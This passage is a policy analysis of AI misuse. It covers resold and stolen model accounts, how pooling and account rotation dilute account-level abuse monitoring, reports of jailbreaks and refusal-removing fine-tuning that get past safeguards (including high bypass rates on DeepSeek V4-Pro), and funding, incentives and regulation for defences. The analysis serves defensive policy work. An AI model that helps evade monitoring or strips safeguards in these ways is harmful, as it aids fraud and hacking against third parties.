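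An identity check establishes who opened an account. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass these checks for others. In an earlier trade of this kind, iris scans for the Worldcoin identity project sold for under $30. A verified AI account may cost more, but the example suggests that a photo check won't necessarily make accounts expensive. The person on record may also be someone who sold their identity for a small payment and never used the model.

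A reseller can get around a rate limit by spreading requests over more accounts. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI services into connections for other software. It traced 1,588 routes from these projects to the services, and 19.1% could choose or rotate between accounts. About 93% of the projects dated from 2026, so the practice is growing fast. The study covers only free access, so it can't show how often resellers spread requests over paid accounts.

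Pooling does the most damage to account-level monitoring. Suppose a check flags 20% of abusive conversations and 0.5% of harmless ones, and each customer has 20 conversations. The table shows the average number of flags an account would get with no abusers among its customers and with one.

| Account | Conversations | Flags with no abuser | Flags with one abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer | 20 | 0.1 | 4 |
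| 50 customers sharing one account | 1,000 | 5 | 8.9 |
| 500 customers spread evenly over ten accounts | 1,000 per account | 5 | 5.4 per account |

Three flags would be good evidence against a customer who is the only user of an account. But a pooled account has about an 88% chance of reaching three flags even with no abuser, and once the reseller rotates accounts, an abuser hardly changes the count. The provider can still notice that an account has more than one user and close the whole pool, but it won't know which customer was dangerous.

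Price also doesn't limit abuse of a stolen account, because the victim pays for the usage. This matters most for attacks that need many attempts, such as long hacking runs.

A model's refusal training and the provider's classifiers work the same way on a stolen or resold account, because they depend on the content of the request. Pogorelec reports that the hacking tool bypasses the models' safety training. A stolen key wouldn't do that alone, so the tool presumably also uses some kind of jailbreak. A stolen account with vetted access is more dangerous, because the provider has relaxed those safeguards for it.

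### What customers can do

Customers have to protect their own keys and logins. Google advises them to search their code for leaked keys, restrict each key to the models it needs, set spending caps, use phishing-resistant logins, and treat any unexpected activation of an AI service as a critical incident. This advice comes from investigating break-ins rather than from controlled trials, so how much theft each step prevents is uncertain.

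A spending cap protects the owner of a stolen key much better than it protects the people the thief attacks. A thief spending $100,000 a day would reach a $500 daily cap in about seven minutes. But $500 would also pay for nearly six full-length attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. Once the thief reaches the cap, the owner's own software may stop working too.

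Alerts on unusual use avoid that problem, but someone has to respond to them, and at the same rate of spending each hour of delay costs about $4,200. Most companies should easily notice a sudden jump to 17 requests a second, but a careful thief could stay closer to normal use. Sugue describes one who kept changing accounts inside the victim's system while watching the bill.

Short-lived keys are worth less to resellers because they soon stop working, in some cases within an hour. Anthropic's seven-day limit for vetted organisations helps against old keys forgotten in published code, but a thief spending $100,000 a day could still run up $700,000 in a week. Short-lived keys also do little against someone who controls the victim's cloud account and can create new ones, as attackers did in some of Google's cases.

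Attackers can also get around stronger logins. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes a group that tricked users into handing over proof that they were already logged in, which let the group skip both the password and the second login check.

Customers who have never switched on an AI service have little reason to set a cap or watch for unusual use. Cloud platforms could protect them by starting every new AI service with a low limit and asking a second person to approve an increase.

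### What providers and governments can do

Providers hardly need more rules against resale, but they have difficulty enforcing the ones they have. Hou and colleagues found that 58 of 62 services prohibited at least one of the practices they studied, such as sharing accounts or redistributing access. *KeyPooling* (2026) notes that OpenAI forbids customers to resell accounts or sell keys.

Checks on payment and location stop some people, but professional resellers have adapted to them. Anthropic requires a phone number, an overseas bank card and a matching billing address, and since April 2026 it has asked some users for a photo ID and live selfie. Qian argues that each new check has created a business that gets around it. A provider might do more by making resale less profitable. It could offer less free credit and limit heavy use of flat-rate subscriptions, though this would make the service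 worse for honest newcomers and heavy users.

Investigators outside the AI companies can help find pools. Team Cymru gave the affected providers the addresses of the relays it identified. This is useful, but a provider doesn't necessarily see the relay's address. The researchers studied a cluster of 304 relays in detail and saw only 17 sending traffic straight to Anthropic. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single company could shut most of them down.

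Providers could also buy access from resellers and send requests they would recognise. If such a request arrived through an ordinary-looking account, the provider would know that the account belonged to the reseller's pool. When two providers' purchases lead to the same reseller, they could compare payment details and close its accounts together. Test purchases are harder for a reseller to avoid than a list of suspicious addresses, because the reseller has to serve new customers to make money.

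Feldman and co-authors argue that the US government already has the tools to go after resellers. One approach is to trace payments. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, which investigators can often trace. Chainalysis sells tracing tools, so it has an interest in this approach. Resellers also take payment through WeChat and Alipay, which would be harder for American investigators to trace, and Qian doesn't think the Chinese government is particularly motivated to stop the trade. Sellers are also difficult to name, and unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found.

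### Whether leaky controls still help

Supporters of access controls can reply, with some justification, that resellers are easier to watch, disrupt and prosecute than many separate abusers. A reseller has to advertise, take payments and stay online, and Team Cymru found thousands of them by scanning the internet. A reseller may also hold records that the provider lacks. The software on most of the relays that Team Cymru first identified can bill each customer separately, and its latest version can review their prompts. If the police seized such a server, they might be able to identify customers who had asked for help with a crime.

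Watching resellers helps only if somebody acts on the information. Four of the 17 services in the study by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues have closed, but this is weak evidence that enforcement works, because small businesses may close for many reasons. An investigation also takes time, so it would probably come too late to stop someone who needs one dangerous answer.

The low prices are a more serious problem for the reply. Restrictions normally make a banned product more expensive, which discourages some buyers. Here, a buyer who accepts the risk of a weaker model and a dishonest seller can pay far less than an honest customer. The controls still impose those risks, and a criminal who knows the seller may be saving every conversation might hesitate.

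Even successful action against resellers would move some abusers to open-weight models. Bitsight found that mentions of models such as GLM and DeepSeek had risen sharply on 16 criminal forums, especially among skilled members. One reseller offered GLM at about 5% of the official price, so some buyers seem to want a cheap service even when they could download the weights. Providers are still better off when an abuser uses a resold account rather than a private model, because their classifiers continue to check the requests.

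It is therefore worth keeping access controls against ordinary misuse and directing more of the effort at resellers. The controls are much less reliable as the main safeguard on a model ability that could cause a disaster if the wrong person used it even once. Resale prices could help providers judge whether their countermeasures are working, because discounts on resold accounts should shrink as accounts become harder to steal, register and replace.

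## What the measures cost and who pays for them

Closing a reseller's accounts prevents harm only if its dangerous customers don't get the same help somewhere else. Most measures developers and providers can take have the same limit. A count of blocked requests or banned accounts therefore overstates what the money achieved, and a fair comparison between investments has to subtract the harm abusers do after switching to another service.

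### Subtracting the abusers who switch

One way to do this is:

net harm prevented = N · (s₀ − s₁) · H − N · (s₀ − s₁) · d · s₂ · H₂

Abusers make N attempts on one route, such as ordinary accounts. The measure lowers the success rate of these attempts from s₀ to s₁, and each success does average harm H. Of the abusers the measure stops, a share d moves to another route, where a share s₂ of them succeeds and each success does harm H₂.

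Suppose abusers make 1,000 attempts and a new safeguard cuts their success rate from 50% to 5%, which stops 450 of them. If 80% of the stopped attempts are retried by another route and 40% of those retries succeed, 144 succeed there, so the safeguard prevents 306 successes instead of 450. If all are retried and 90% succeed, it prevents only 45. The table also includes cost, assuming that the safeguard costs $1 million and that a success does equal harm on either route.

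| Share who move | Success rate elsewhere | Successes prevented | Cost of preventing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 450 | $2,200 |
| 80% | 40% | 306 | $3,300 |
| 100% | 40% | 270 | $3,700 |
| 100% | 90% | 45 | $22,200 |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a safeguard can be worth paying for even if everyone it stops goes elsewhere, as long as enough of them fail there.

The formula also helps to compare different kinds of defence. Suppose $1 million of software repairs would prevent 100 successful attacks, whichever model the attackers use. That is $10,000 each, so the safeguard is the better purchase unless more than about 78% of the people it stops succeed elsewhere. (Attackers can also move to software that nobody has repaired, which would make the repairs worth less.)

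Averages are a poor way to assess the worst harms. If one of the 450 stopped attempts would have done 10,000 times as much damage as an ordinary scam, what the person behind it does next matters more than what the people behind the other 449 do.

Good estimates of d are hard to find, partly because providers usually can't see what banned users do next. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that most evaluations don't systematically compare a new model with what abusers could already use.

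OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) provides a little more evidence on s₂. It reports that on most of the company's biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. If OpenAI had withheld the weights, an abuser could have found a similar model, though the test results don't show how many would have looked for one.

### What governments and companies report spending

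Public spending on this problem is small, and the published figures mostly combine it with other work. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that the US budget for fiscal 2026 includes $10 million for CAISI, the government centre that assessed GLM-5.3's hacking abilities in September. Another $45 million goes to AI research elsewhere in NIST, CAISI's parent agency, including attack tests and model evaluation. The two sums make up about 3% of NIST's budget.

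SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million fund that Britain's AI Security Institute opened soon after it was renamed in February 2025. The fund offers up to £200,000 per project and covers several topics, including misuse. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the institute also awarded about £4 million to 20 projects on how AI affects systems such as healthcare and energy grids, which is closer to research on defences outside the model. The institute says on its website that it is mobilising more than £15 million in grants. These totals may overlap, so adding them could count the same money twice.

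Alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, has received more funding. The Alignment Project, an international fund whose backers include the UK institute, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Some of this work may also help prevent abuse.

At least one grant programme explicitly covers tamper resistance. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the AI company's fine-tuning service. Its suggested topics include safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning, and estimates of how far those safeguards weaken as an attacker uses more time, data or effort. Credits don't pay salaries, but they suit this work. If an attack costs $20 in computing, $50,000 would pay for 2,500 attacks, enough to test quite a few defences properly.

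It is much harder to find out what AI companies spend on their own safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company uses alignment training, isolated test environments, blocking and monitoring. To compare investments, outsiders would also need to know how many people work on misuse and how much computing the safeguards use. The available measurements cover single techniques, such as data filtering that used under 1% of training compute or a probe that reduced a system's output by about 5%. They leave out the investigators, reviewers and support staff, who may well cost more.

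Companies more readily publicise what they give away. The $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic offered for Project Glasswing is larger than any of the grant programmes above. But credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and these were for finding flaws in other people's software, not for preventing abuse of Claude.

### Why open-weight developers have little reason to pay

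When a criminal uses an altered open-weight model for fraud, the victims bear the loss and the developer usually pays nothing. Other developers may bear some of the cost too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, whose providers then have to fix them.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows how little protection a developer may provide. Pelrine's *Security Stress Test* reports that attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every field tested, including cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked on V4-Pro unchanged. Blocking it would have made DeepSeek's hosted service safer, though it wouldn't have stopped people who download the weights and remove the refusals.

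A developer can also argue, often correctly, that abusers can use other models. If ten models are about equally dangerous and nine have no lasting protection, protecting the tenth achieves very little, because d and s₂ are both high. Protecting all ten might achieve a lot, but no developer gains by going first. This is a strong reason for a common rule, or for public money to develop methods that every developer can use.

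Researchers also have weak incentives. Casper and colleagues describe work on these safeguards as a risky investment with limited reward, since even a successful method gives only partial protection. They criticise some major developers for obstructing honest safety tests with legal terms or technical barriers, and for failing to promise consistently that they won't penalise the testers. Developers could remove these obstacles and make that promise at almost no cost.

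### Who reports tampering tests

Testing how dangerous a model becomes after tampering costs far less than preventing the tampering. Even so, gpt-oss was the only model in Casper and colleagues' 2025 survey whose developer had reported such a test. The developer, OpenAI, also asked outsiders to check its method. One of them, the non-profit AI evaluator METR (2025), reviewed an early draft and preliminary results but didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

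At least one other developer has since reported such tests. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company found that these versions offered no help beyond what existing open-weight models could already give, and used this result in deciding to release the original models. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release, looking at general misuse, risks to vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and behaviour such as scheming.

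This test seems to have been milder than OpenAI's. Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to get better at biology and hacking, whereas Thinking Machines describes training its models only to comply. Its test is a good guide to what an ordinary abuser gets from a version without refusals, but not to what a well-funded group could add. The post also gives conclusions without scores, so readers can't judge how close the comparison was.

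Z.ai now supports such tests in principle. It wrote the November 2026 risk management framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and the framework calls worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step" for an open release. This is a considerable change from 2025, when Casper and colleagues found in their survey that the documentation for Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard they looked for.

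The framework came out after GLM-5.3 and describes that model's safety evaluations only in general terms. A published tampering test would have been especially useful for this model. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, Z.ai admits in the model card that GLM-5.3's hacking ability developed faster than it had expected. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass.

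Tse and colleagues would scale testing to a model's ability. A release that surpasses the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one far below them would need only simpler tests and self-regulation. They also think an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't choose who uses it. Scaling the tests is a sensible way to avoid burdening small developers, but the framework has no legal force, and one of its two sponsors would be among the companies following it.

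### Why closed providers hesitate

Providers of closed models have a clear commercial reason to stop others from copying them, because a copy competes with the original. They have less incentive to stop people from using the models for fraud or hacking, since most of the victims are other people. When a thief uses a customer's stolen API key, the provider earns money from the theft unless it waives the customer's bill.

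Safeguards also drive away customers. Suppose a provider has a million customers who each pay $20 a month, and 0.5% of them leave because of a stricter filter. The provider loses $1.2 million a year, while most of the harm the filter prevents would not have cost the provider money. Good figures on how many customers leave are hard to find. But Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after American models blocked its requests, which shows that false alarms can send even a security team to a competitor.

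False alarms also impose costs on the customers who stay. If a safeguard costs the provider $1 million and produces 50,000 false alarms, each wasting $20 worth of an honest customer's time, its total cost is $2 million. A funder who looks only at the provider's budget would count half of that.

Providers therefore have more reason to reduce false alarms than to catch more abuse. A more accurate classifier can do both, so this isn't necessarily bad. But a provider may loosen its safeguards to keep customers when its competitors are less strict. A minimum standard for all providers would reduce that pressure, though it wouldn't bind people who run open-weight models themselves.

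### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives companies a financial reason to take some of these risks seriously. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to make changes, and have a model withdrawn. Companies that build on a model can complain to the office about its provider, and people who work with a provider can report violations confidentially.

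The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so even a fairly small developer could face a serious penalty.

Most of the EU AI Act's basic duties for model providers have little to do with abuse. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

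Developers who publish their models' weights still have these heavier duties. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Some of these duties fit open-weight models badly, since a developer can't report incidents it never hears about. Adversarial tests could be very useful, but only if they include fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, the AI Office could also run such tests itself without asking the developer for access.

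According to Tse and colleagues, people who fine-tune a model become its legal provider when they significantly change its generality, abilities or systemic risk. A law firm that fine-tunes a model to draft contracts would be unlikely to reach that point, while someone who makes a model much better at hacking might. Removing refusals is harder to classify because it makes a model more dangerous without improving its abilities. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harm, and an anonymous uploader would be difficult to fine in any case.

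The EU has also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or explicit content depicting people without their consent. The ban takes effect on December 2, 2026, according to Gao. It addresses one of the most common abuses of altered image models, but it will be hard to enforce against copies people already have.

Enforcement will depend on staff as well as legal powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models has 36 people. A team that size can't thoroughly test every important model, let alone the altered versions, so it will have to rely heavily on what companies tell it.

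### The United States, China and the companies in between

American policy relies more on cooperation. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and to develop a classified way to measure their hacking abilities. The government can still compel developers in individual cases. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such an order could not have recalled an open-weight model. Courts might hold a careless developer liable under tort law, but only after someone has been harmed.

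Several of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Tse and colleagues report that the country's national cybersecurity standards committee wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on safety rules, warn users about risks and state which uses are forbidden. But such restrictions often don't carry over when people upload altered versions of a model.

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, proposes testing how well a model resists the removal of its refusals before anyone releases the weights, and placing legal obligations on inference providers, the companies that run models for paying customers. These obligations would probably be easier to enforce than rules for people who alter models, because inference providers are identifiable businesses with bank accounts and customer records. They would also make companies that earn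 money from open-weight models pay for some of the monitoring, which the original developers can't do.
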